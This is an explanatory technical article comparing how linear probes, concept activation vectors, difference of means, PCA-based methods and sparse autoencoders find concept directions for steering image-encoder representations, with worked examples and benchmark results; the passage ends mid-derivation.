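# Steering image representations toward or away from chosen concepts: how linear probes, concept activation vectors, difference of means and sparse autoencoders compare

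## What does it mean to steer an image representation?

Steering an image representation means changing the vector, or list of numbers, that a pretrained neural network computes for a picture, so that it expresses a chosen concept more or less strongly. The concept can be any property a person can name and label in images, such as "smiling", "watermark" or "water background". The edit happens after the network computes the vector and before anything else uses it, and it leaves both the picture and the network unchanged. Most methods edit the vector by moving it along one direction. Linear probes, concept activation vectors, difference of means and sparse autoencoders are different ways of finding that direction.

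### What an image encoder produces

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into vectors. Most current encoders are vision transformers, which cut the picture into a grid of patches and compute one vector for each patch. CLIP, one of the most widely used encoders, adds an extra vector, the class (CLS) token, and passes all the vectors together through a stack of layers in which they exchange information (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*). After the last layer, the CLS token serves as a summary of the whole picture. Some encoders average the patch vectors instead. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of another encoder, DINOv2, that produces 261 vectors of 768 numbers each: 256 for the patches, one CLS token and four auxiliary "register" vectors that belong to no patch. Steering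 can change any of these vectors, but most comparisons of methods use the summary vector, written h from here on.

Encoders differ in what they learned from. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map their inputs into the same vector space. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image–text pairs, raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the true pairs, and lowers it for all the mismatched ones. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, which replaces this comparison across the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for every image–text pair. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that its successor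 does better at every model size.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without captions. A "student" network receives one crop of an image and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network for a different crop. The student also learns to match the teacher's output for patches that are hidden from the student. Oquab and colleagues left out text because captions only approximate what an image contains, so training on them can lose detail. Leaving out text also means that DINOv2 on its own has no word vectors to compare an image with.

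### From vector to class label

To get a label from h, researchers use one of two kinds of classifier. One is a small classifier trained on the vectors that a frozen encoder produces for labelled images. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, uses a network of one or two layers. The simplest such classifier is linear. It gives class k the score w_k·h + b_k, where w_k is a learned weight vector and b_k is a constant, and picks the class with the highest score.

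CLIP and SigLIP also allow zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled images. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a tabby cat", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. Radford and colleagues point out that this too is a linear classifier, with weights that come from the text encoder. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. On most datasets, though, zero-shot classification was 10 to 25 points less accurate than a linear classifier trained on all the labels.

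If steering adds αv to h, a linear classifier's score for class k changes by exactly α(w_k·v). The score rises for classes whose weight vectors point along v, falls for those whose weight vectors point against it, and doesn't change for those at right angles to it. The formula isn't exact for zero-shot classification, because cosine similarity ignores length. With a large enough α, the original image has little effect on the label, and every image gets the class that best matches v.

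### Concepts as directions

Steering this way assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) connects its appeal to an early finding about word vectors: "king" minus "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector turned male words into female ones. For images, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) states the hypothesis using counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an image that differ only in the concept. By its definition, a concept is linear if the difference between the two images' vectors is a multiple of the same vector v in every pair, though the multiple may vary. Linear separability is a different condition, which requires only that a flat boundary divide the images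 with the concept from those without it.

Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 encoders on ten families of concepts, including number, age and cleanliness. Real photographs rarely come in pairs that differ only in the concept, so they built approximate pairs. For example, they matched images of "two" with images of "three" so that the paired images were as close as possible in vector space. They then averaged the differences over all pairs but one and measured the cosine between that average and the difference for the remaining pair. Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, the cosine beat a random baseline in 99.1% of 2,530 tests. When the direction came from one kind of image and the test pairs from another, the cosine beat the baseline in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests. This second rate varied widely between concepts. It was 99.3% for the change from dog to horse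 across photographs, sketches and other styles, but 18.3% for the change from dry to wet across different subjects.

A direction can also beat chance while capturing little of the change between images. For the change from two to three, a CLIP model passed every test across kinds of image, while an encoder trained on class labels failed eight of twelve. But CLIP's cosines ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind of image and only from 0.08 to 0.29 across kinds, such as from handwritten digits to hands raising fingers. The square of a cosine is the share of a difference's squared length that lies along the direction. The shared direction therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the change within one kind of image, and less than a tenth across kinds.

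Some concepts may not be captured by a single direction. The best-known example comes from language models, where *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles, though *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) has since contested the circle for weekdays. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that a patch's position in the picture occupies a plane in the final layers, so one direction cannot describe it. They also propose that concepts in general are bounded regions around typical examples. If so, pushing a vector toward "rabbit" first moves it closer to the vectors of rabbit images and then past them, to places where no real image lies. They offer this as a hypothesis with some supporting evidence, and they illustrate the overshoot with a diagram rather than a measurement.

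Lee and colleagues conclude that the universal version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are linear, is false, and that the weaker claim that *some* concepts are linear is almost impossible to refute. They recommend asking whether a specific concept is linear in a specific model, layer and dataset. The results for images support this approach. A direction is a reasonable first guess, but researchers have to check whether it works for each concept and each kind of picture.

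### More concepts than dimensions

Even a perfectly linear concept can be hard to change without changing others. If every concept had a direction at right angles to all the others, moving along one would leave the rest unchanged. But a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 such directions, and an encoder may well represent more concepts than that. Representing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition (2022)* demonstrated it in small artificial networks but cautioned that it was very unclear what carried over to real ones.

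Steering a representation toward one concept can unintentionally change others, as a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. Three directions of length 1 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so any two have a dot product of −1/2. Moving a vector by α along the first direction raises its reading there (its dot product with that direction) by α and lowers its readings along the other two by α/2 each. In general, moving a vector by α along v changes its reading along any other direction w by α(w·v).

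Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on how much directions must overlap. Among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, some pair must have a dot product of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))), ignoring the sign. Fel and colleagues extracted 32,000 directions from DINOv2's 768-dimensional vectors, which gives a bound of about 0.036, so fitting that many directions into the space forces very little overlap on any one pair. The directions they found overlap far more. Some form tight clusters, and some are almost exactly opposite, as with white shirts and black shirts. They chose the number 32,000, so it isn't a count of what DINOv2 represents, but the comparison suggests that most of the trouble for steering comes from how the directions are arranged, and less from having too few dimensions.

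### Addition and projection

Two operations do most of the work. *Addition* moves the representation by a chosen amount along the concept direction:

h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive value strengthens the concept and a negative value weakens it. *Projection* removes whatever part of the representation lies along the direction. For a v of length 1, it is

h − (v·h)v

For example, an image might have the representation h = (2, 1, 3), and the direction for "smiling" might be v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The length of v is 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The reading for "smiling" is v·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. In the same example, "mouth open" has the direction (0, 1, 0), which overlaps with v, and "eyeglasses" has the direction (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to v.

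| Operation | Resulting vector | Smiling | Mouth open | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Addition, α = 2 | (3.2, 2.6, 3) | 4 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Addition, α = −1 | (1.4, 0.2, 3) | 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Projection | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | −0.6 | 3 |

Each operation changes "smiling" as intended and leaves "eyeglasses" alone, but "mouth open" changes along with "smiling". The table also shows that projection is addition with α = −(v·h), a strength that the formula sets separately for each image. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose projection for their benchmark because it leaves no strength to tune. However, a reading of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is absent. If unsmiling faces have an average reading of 0.5, projection moves both smiling and unsmiling faces to 0, which erases the difference between them but turns neither into an ordinary unsmiling face.

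Adding a concept and removing one are different tasks, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. Suppose an encoder spreads "smiling" over two separate directions. If only one is projected out, a classifier can still detect the smile from the other, so the removal has failed. Yet adding that same direction may be enough to make the classifier detect a smile. The two tasks also need different tests. A removal test should check whether the steered vector now behaves like that of the same picture without the concept, and whether images that never had the concept keep their labels. An addition test has to start from images that lack the concept, then measure how strongly the concept appears, what else changed, and whether the vector still resembles that of any real picture, because α has no natural upper limit. Zaigrajew and colleagues test removal only.

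### Why people steer encoders

One reason to steer a representation is to find out what the model uses. A probe may detect a concept in h with high accuracy even if the downstream classifier ignores it. Lee and colleagues distinguish what a representation contains from what later computation does with it. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn? (2026)*, a study of networks that recognise individual animals, makes the same distinction and uses intervention as the stronger test. If moving h along v changes the output, the model is sensitive to that direction. An unchanged output is less informative because the model may still get the same concept from another direction.

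A more practical reason is to suppress a misleading cue. One collection of skin-lesion photographs in the benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues deliberately includes such a cue. A ruler appears in 81% of the malignant training images and 31% of the benign ones, and in the test images the pattern reverses, to 8% and 86%. A classifier that has learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer will fail on the test images, and removing "ruler" from the representation might fix this without retraining the encoder. Joseph and colleagues work on a similar weakness in CLIP, which can label a photograph a tiger just because the word "tiger" is written across it.

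Many chatbots that accept pictures also use an image encoder, and pass its vectors to a language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models (2026)* ranks SigLIP 2 models highest for this role. Steering the encoder's vectors changes the language model's input without changing the picture or the user's question. *Decoder-as-a-Probe (2026)* takes this approach and looks for the concept directions in the language model's output vocabulary.

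## How do labelled images give a concept direction?

To find a direction for "smiling", a researcher runs images of smiling and unsmiling faces through the encoder and looks for a vector that leads from the unsmiling representations to the smiling ones. The researcher can train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights as the vector, or subtract the average unsmiling representation from the average smiling one. These methods can give quite different directions from the same images, even when both detect the concept about equally well.

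### Classifier weights

A linear probe gives each representation h the score w·h + b and predicts the concept when the score is positive. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the flat boundary where the score is zero, so a step of a given length raises the score most when it is taken along w. This makes w a natural candidate for the concept direction.

Logistic regression, a common way to train such a probe, converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). It then chooses w and b to make the true labels as probable as possible, subject to a penalty (λ/2)|w|² that keeps the weights small. At the best w the derivative of this objective is zero, which gives

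w = (1/λn) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

Here n is the number of images, and yᵢ is 1 for an image with the concept and 0 for one without. The weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the training representations, with positive weights for images that have the concept and negative weights for the others. The size of each weight is proportional to the classifier's error on that image. An image whose correct label is assigned probability 0.99 has a fiftieth of the influence of one whose correct label is assigned 0.5.

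A linear support vector machine (SVM) instead uses the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets, and penalises images that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Its w is also a weighted sum of representations, but images outside the margin on the correct side get a weight of zero, so only the remaining images, called support vectors, determine the direction.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from random images, using the activations of a layer inside an image classifier. They named the vector at right angles to the linear classifier's boundary a concept activation vector (CAV). They used it to test what the network depended on, not to change the network's output. For each zebra image, they computed how fast the "zebra" score rises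 as the layer's activations h start to move along the CAV v. This rate is ∇g(h)·v, where g is the part of the network that turns h into the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which the rate is positive.

Any two sets of images produce some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and kept a concept only if its TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5. They found that stripes were important for zebras and red for fire engines, as anyone would expect. Using just 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine, they also found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

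The rate describes an infinitely small step along v, and steering takes a larger step in the same direction. If the classifier after h is linear, the rate for class k is w_k·v for every image, which also determines how much steering changes the score. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) lists later uses of CAVs, including making unsmiling faces smile in an image generator and training networks to stop relying on shortcuts. In their steering benchmark, Zaigrajew and colleagues use "CAV" for any concept direction, whether or not it comes from a classifier.

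### Differences of means and medians

Let m₁ be the average representation of the images with the concept and m₀ the average of those without. The difference of means is

δ = m₁ − m₀

Every image in a set counts equally, however easy it is to classify. If the concept adds the same shift to every image and the two sets are otherwise alike, δ estimates that shift. The difference of medians replaces each average with a median, taken separately for each coordinate, so a few unusual images have less influence.

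Two more recent methods turn out to be the difference of means under other names. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, wanted a quicker substitute for the SVM. Their method averages all the images in both sets to get a global mean m, and then takes the vector from m to m₁. If a share p of the images has the concept, then m = pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀, and therefore

m₁ − m = (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) = (1 − p)δ

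With balanced sets, p is 1/2, so FastCAV gives exactly half of δ, and the two vectors are identical once scaled to length 1. Zaigrajew and colleagues prove this result for balanced sets. The algebra shows that unbalanced sets change only the vector's length, as long as m is the average over every image.

The pattern-based CAV of Pahde and colleagues reverses the usual regression. A probe predicts the label from the representation, whereas their method predicts each coordinate of the representation from the label y. The slope of that regression is cov(h, y)/var(y). With labels of 0 and 1, the average of y is p and the average of hy is pm₁, so

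cov(h, y) = pm₁ − p(pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀) = p(1 − p)δ

var(y) = p(1 − p)

and the ratio is δ, whatever the balance. In the experiments by Zaigrajew and colleagues, the directions from the three methods had cosine similarities above 0.99, and only rounding errors separated them. Their matching results in a benchmark therefore count as one result for one method.

### Filters and patterns

The classifier's weights and the difference of means measure different things, as an example from brain imaging shows. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1), giving the second sensor a weight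 of the same size as the first even though it records no brain signal.

The weights (1, −1) are a *filter*, which extracts the signal from the data. The *pattern* is (1, 0), which describes how the data change when the signal changes. Haufe and colleagues point out that someone building a brain–computer interface needs a good filter, while a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern. Steering changes the data, so it seems to need the pattern.

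There is a simple relation between the two when each group follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies within a group and how the coordinates vary together. The ideal linear classifier then has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹δ

The pattern is δ, which can be recovered by multiplying the filter by Σ. Haufe and colleagues' general conversion multiplies the filter by the covariance of the data and divides by the variance of the filter's output. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses this conversion to map which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's predictions.

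If every coordinate varies equally within the groups and none are correlated, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix I, and the filter and pattern point the same way. Otherwise, the penalty on the weights affects how far the probe's direction is from the pattern. Ridge regression, a linear classifier trained with squared errors, gives the direction (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. This direction is close to the filter when λ is near zero and approaches the difference of means as λ grows. Two papers' linear probes may therefore have noticeably different directions if they were trained with different penalties.

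Σ is also hard to learn from few images, which may be why the two kinds of direction are sometimes similar. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with SVM weights on seven networks, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones. The layers had an average of 140,000 to 900,000 dimensions, depending on the network, and the average cosine between the two directions was between 0.81 and 0.90. In the usual setting for steering, with a summary vector of 768 numbers and a thousand images, a classifier can exploit correlations more easily, so the two directions may be less similar.

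Filters and patterns also change in opposite ways when a coordinate is rescaled. Pahde and colleagues prove that multiplying one coordinate by γ multiplies that entry of the difference of means by γ, but divides the matching weight of an unpenalised logistic regression by γ. A coordinate that the concept changes a lot can therefore get a small weight. They also tested both kinds of direction on images to which they had added a concept, such as a printed timestamp, so that they knew how the activations really changed. In every layer of the network they examined most closely, the difference of means was closer to the real change, while the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

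### A worked example

A case with two coordinates shows what each choice does when a researcher projects it out. Suppose the group means differ by δ = (1, 0.8). Within each group both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8:

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

w = Σ⁻¹δ = (1/0.36) (1 − 0.64, −0.8 + 0.8) = (1, 0)

The ideal classifier does not use h₂, the second coordinate, even though the concept shifts it by 0.8. Within a group, an image whose h₁ is higher by 1 has an h₂ that is higher by 0.8 on average. The concept changes the two coordinates in the same proportion, so h₂ adds no evidence beyond h₁.

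For Gaussian groups, detection AUC follows from the gap d between the average readings and the standard deviation s within each group. The difference between two random readings, one from each group, has mean d and standard deviation s√2, so

AUC = Φ(d/(s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Along (1, 0) both d and s are 1, and the AUC is 0.76. Along δ it is 0.75, so as detectors the two directions are almost equally good.

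Removing the two directions has very different effects. Projecting out (1, 0) sets h₁ to zero and leaves h₂ unchanged. The groups still differ by 0.8 in h₂, so a new classifier can detect the concept with an AUC of Φ(0.57), or 0.71. The original probe now fails completely, even though the concept is nearly as easy to detect as before. Projecting out δ leaves only the component along (−0.8, 1), where the gap between the groups is −0.8 + 0.8 = 0, so the AUC falls to 0.5, which is chance.

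The same reasoning holds in any number of dimensions. Projecting out a vector v of length 1 changes the difference of means from δ to δ − (v·δ)v, which is zero only if v points in the same direction as δ or the opposite one. *LEACE* (2023) proves that once the group means are equal, no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, including the usual training losses.

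*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains the limits of the guarantee. Nonlinear classifiers may still find the concept, and AUC can differ from 0.5 even when the two groups have equal averages, because it depends on how the readings rank. For example, if every image without the concept has a reading of 0, while two-thirds of those with it have a reading of 1 and the rest have −2, both averages are 0 but the AUC is 0.67. This can't happen in the worked example, because the two groups have identical distributions after the projection.

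The more thorough removal also loses more of the original variation in h₂ within each group. The table compares the two directions with ridge regression at λ = 1, which falls between them. The last column shows how much of this variation a linear predictor can still recover from the steered vector.

| Direction projected out | AUC along it before | AUC of the best linear classifier afterwards | Variance removed within each group | Variation in h₂ still recoverable |
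|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal classifier, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 50% | 100% |
| Ridge regression, (1, 0.59) | 0.75 | 0.59 | 85% | 69% |
| Difference of means, (1, 0.8) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 89% | 36% |

If another task depends on h₂, projecting out the difference of means, δ, removes most of the information that task needs, because δ happens to lie close to the direction in which images vary most for reasons unrelated to the concept. LEACE avoids part of this loss by taking the covariance into account when it projects.

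The difference of means is more clearly the better direction for adding the concept, at least in this idealised case. Adding δ to the average representation without the concept produces the average representation with it. Adding (1, 0) raises the ideal classifier's score by the same amount but leaves h₂ unchanged, so the result misses that average.

A filter can also produce wrong results in the sensitivity test for which Kim and colleagues designed CAVs. If a class's score is 0.8h₁ − h₂, adding δ changes it by 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the class doesn't depend on the concept. Along (1, 0), however, the score rises at a rate of 0.8, so the test would give a false positive. Pahde and colleagues demonstrate the same failure with simulated data, where changing the direction of unrelated noise changed the apparent sensitivity of a model that didn't use the concept.

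Small gaps like the one between 0.76 and 0.75 also occur in other data. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) rotated a concept vector away from its trained position in simulated two- and three-dimensional data, and the classification loss stayed fairly low over a considerable range. Training for accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine the direction very precisely. Walker instead finds pairs of representations that lie opposite each other across the boundary between two concepts, and fits a vector to the directions of the differences within the pairs.

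### Principal components, LAT and AurA

Zaigrajew and colleagues also test several directions that don't rely on a trained classifier or a difference of averages. Some use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. When PCA is applied to both sets of images together, it doesn't use the labels, so it finds the concept only if the concept is the main source of variation. A variant uses only the images with the concept, but it can miss the concept entirely, because something that all the images share equally doesn't vary among them. PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, which doesn't matter for projection, but anyone who wants to add the concept has to work out which sign points toward it.

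Linear artificial tomography (LAT) applies the same idea to differences between representations. It pairs each image that has the concept with one that lacks it, subtracts one representation from the other, scales each difference to length 1, and takes the first principal component. With counterfactual pairs, the subtraction cancels most of what is unrelated to the concept. For ordinary photographs, Zaigrajew and colleagues pair images at random, so each difference also includes everything else that distinguishes the two images. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. If every pair is subtracted in the same order, that average is close to the concept direction, so this step can remove much of that direction from the data.

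AurA treats each coordinate as a separate detector of the concept. It computes AUCⱼ, the AUC of coordinate j alone, and gives that coordinate a weight of 2(AUCⱼ − 0.5), or zero if AUCⱼ is 0.5 or less. In the worked example, the coordinates have AUCs of 0.76 and 0.71, which gives a direction of about (1, 0.82), almost the same as the difference of means. The two directions are similar because both methods ignore correlations between coordinates. They differ when the concept lowers a coordinate. With a mean difference of (1, −0.8), AurA would give h₂ zero weight and return (1, 0).

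### Choosing the images without the concept

Every method that uses labels compares images of the concept with other images, and the choice of those other images changes the direction. Kim and colleagues used random images by default, but for fine distinctions they built *relative* CAVs, which compare the concept with related concepts. For example, a direction for "striped" learned against random photographs may capture what textures have in common, while one learned against dotted and meshed textures captures what sets stripes apart from other textures.

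Chance also affects the direction, especially when there are few images. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the same 60 concept images and drew 30 different sets of 60 random images. Across the seven networks on which they could run both an SVM and FastCAV, directions from different draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM and 0.60 to 0.83 for FastCAV. Part of the SVM's instability came from randomness in its training procedure. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that on face photographs, the difference of means and related methods stabilised at about 300 images per set, while classifier weights were still improving at 500.

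More images don't help if the two sets differ in something besides the concept. In the training images of Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs with artificially replaced backgrounds, 1,057 of the 1,241 birds on water are waterbirds (85%), but only 56 of the 3,554 on land are (under 2%). Comparing random water images with random land images therefore mostly compares waterbirds with landbirds. If bird type and background each add a fixed vector to the representation, the difference of means contains the whole background vector plus 84% of the bird-type vector, which is the difference between the two shares of waterbirds.

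In preliminary experiments, Zaigrajew and colleagues found that with naive sampling, the directions captured the bird and not the background. They solved the problem by holding the type of bird constant. For "land" they compared landbirds on land with landbirds on water, and for "water" they compared waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land. This leaves few images for one side of each comparison, because the training set has only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

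Ordinary photographs have the same problem, though less obviously. In CelebA, a collection of faces with 40 labelled attributes, 99.96% of the training images with a mustache are labelled "male", compared with about 39% of the rest. By the same arithmetic, a difference of means for "mustache" with random negatives includes about 60% of the vector for "male". Projecting out this mustache direction would weaken a classifier that tells men from women, even on faces without a mustache. A researcher could again compare men with mustaches to men without, but matching each further attribute leaves fewer images. Counterfactual pairs avoid the problem because the two images in a pair differ only in the concept. Software can make such pairs by adding a watermark or a blur to any picture, but they are much harder to make for a mustache.

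## How does a sparse autoencoder give a concept direction?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions from image representations without concept labels, whereas linear probes and differences of means need images that someone has already sorted by concept. The SAE rebuilds each representation by adding up a few of these directions. If one of them happens to match "mustache", a researcher can steer along it, but finding out which one matches usually does require concept labels.

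### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

An SAE is a small network that takes the image encoder's output h as its input. Its own encoder turns h into a code z, which has one number for each feature, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and b_enc are learned constants. Feature j has an encoder vector eⱼ (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly the feature responds to h. It also has a decoder vector dⱼ (a column of W_dec), which the decoder multiplies by zⱼ and adds to the output. The SAEs that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained have 24,576 features for representations of 768 numbers.

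With that many features, a network could copy its input perfectly without learning anything useful, so training also has to limit how many are active at once. One way is to add an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the resulting loss as

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Its effect is easiest to see with a single feature whose decoder vector has length 1. If h − b contains an amount a of that vector, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. The penalty therefore switches off weak features, but it also makes the strong ones too small.

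A TopK SAE keeps the k largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero, instead of using an L1 penalty. Zaigrajew and colleagues used k = 64, so about one feature in 400 is active for any image. With an L1 penalty, the number of active features varies. In the SAEs of Joseph and colleagues, an image patch typically activated 300 to 700 of 49,152 features. Olson and colleagues also tested gated SAEs, which decide whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, and found little difference between the three designs when they trained classifiers on the codes.

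None of these losses uses concept labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained SAEs on representations of general web images, then used the same SAEs for faces, birds and skin lesions.

A toy SAE with four features for three-number representations shows the steps. Both constants are zero and k = 2.

| Feature | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | (1, −0.75, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Mouth open | (0, 1.25, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
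| Dark background | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Light background | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

For an image with h = (2.6, 0.8, 0.5), the dot products with the encoder vectors are 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes the last and TopK removes the third, which leaves

z = (2, 1, 0, 0)

ĥ = 2(1, 0, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6, 0.8, 0)

The reconstruction error h − ĥ is (0, 0, 0.5), so the SAE has lost the dark background.

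The encoder and decoder vectors for "smiling" differ because an open mouth also raises the first coordinate. The encoder vector subtracts enough of the second coordinate to cancel that increase, so an open mouth alone doesn't register as a smile. Haufe and colleagues would call the encoder vector a filter and the decoder vector a pattern.

### Steering through the code

The most direct way to steer is to overwrite one feature's value and decode the result. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) gave a plain white image to a CLIP encoder, set one feature to a fixed value at every position, and passed the decoded vectors to a chatbot that accepts pictures. They compared the chatbot's one-word description with the feature's label. To remove a concept, Joseph and colleagues set a group of features to zero.

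A researcher can also add a decoder vector directly to the representation, as h + αdⱼ. Another option is to compute a direction w from the codes of labelled images, for example a difference of means or the weights of a probe, and map it back to the representation space with v = W_dec w. The resulting v can be used with addition or projection like any other concept direction.

Decoding a changed code has a side effect. If z′ is the new code, the decoder's output is

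W_dec z′ + b = h + W_dec(z′ − z) − (h − ĥ)

The middle term is the intended change. The last term is the reconstruction error, and it appears even if the code hasn't changed at all. Adding only the decoded change to the original avoids it:

h + W_dec(z′ − z)

If only feature j changes, this is the same as adding its decoder vector with α = z′ⱼ − zⱼ. The table shows the results of several operations on the toy image. The last three columns give the dot products with the encoder vectors, before ReLU and TopK.

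| Operation | Resulting vector | Smiling | Mouth open | Dark background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Set "smiling" to zero and decode | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set "smiling" to zero, add only the decoded change | (0.6, 0.8, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Project out the decoder vector | (0, 0.8, 0.5) | −0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Project out the encoder vector | (1.32, 1.76, 0.5) | 0 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

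### How large is the reconstruction error?

In real encoders, the reconstruction error can be large enough to sharply reduce classification accuracy. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, replaced CLIP's summary vectors with their reconstructions and measured zero-shot accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the accuracy of the smaller of two CLIP models fell from 56.6% to 36.3% with one variant of the reconstruction and to 30.6% with another. On CIFAR-100, another such collection, the same model lost only about three points.

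Their own method adds the decoded change instead, and with it the same model reached 58.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. The method multiplies every active feature by γ and adds λ times the decoded change (λ is a step size here, not the L1 penalty). With α = λ(γ − 1), the result is

h + α(h − b) − α(h − ĥ)

The error now enters only in proportion to α. A perfect SAE would make this method unnecessary, because h + α(h − b) is a step away from the average image and can be computed without an SAE. The method amplifies whatever features are active, so it needs no labels but doesn't target a named concept.

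The usual measure of reconstruction quality is R², the share of the variation between representations that the reconstruction captures. Zaigrajew and colleagues report these values for their TopK SAEs:

| Images | CLIP | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| CelebA faces | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Waterbirds | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
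| Ten ImageNet classes, clean | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| The same classes, corrupted by blur, noise and similar effects | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Even the good R² values leave a sizeable error. Its typical length, relative to a representation's distance from the average, is √(1 − R²), which is 30% for an R² of 0.91 and 55% for an R² of 0.70.

Adding only the decoded change keeps this error out of the steered vector, but the features can't change any part of the concept that lies in the error. In the toy example, setting "dark background" to zero does nothing, because TopK had already set it to zero. This seems to happen in practice too. In the last two rows of the table, reconstructions get worse when the concept, here a corruption, is present, which suggests that the SAE misses part of what the corruption adds. Printed watermarks lower R² by the same amounts for CLIP and SigLIP.

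An SAE's code can keep the information a classifier needs even when it reconstructs the original vector poorly. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on SAE codes and on the original vectors. On ImageNet, the classifiers trained on codes were slightly more accurate, at 83.8% against 83.2% when the vectors came from DINOv2 and 81.9% against 79.7% when they came from CLIP. A newly trained classifier can adapt to the code, whereas zero-shot classification uses text vectors that fit the original representations. The codes transferred less well than the original vectors to drawings, paintings and other artistic versions of the same classes, where using them lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 75.2% to 66.3%.

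### Averages in the code and averages of representations

It may seem that a difference of means should improve if it is taken in the code, where each feature is supposed to stand for something distinct. But the decoder is linear apart from its constant, so decoding the difference between two average codes gives the difference between two average reconstructions. If z̄₁ and z̄₀ are the average codes with and without the concept, and ε̄₁ and ε̄₀ are the average reconstruction errors, then

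W_dec(z̄₁ − z̄₀) = δ − (ε̄₁ − ε̄₀)

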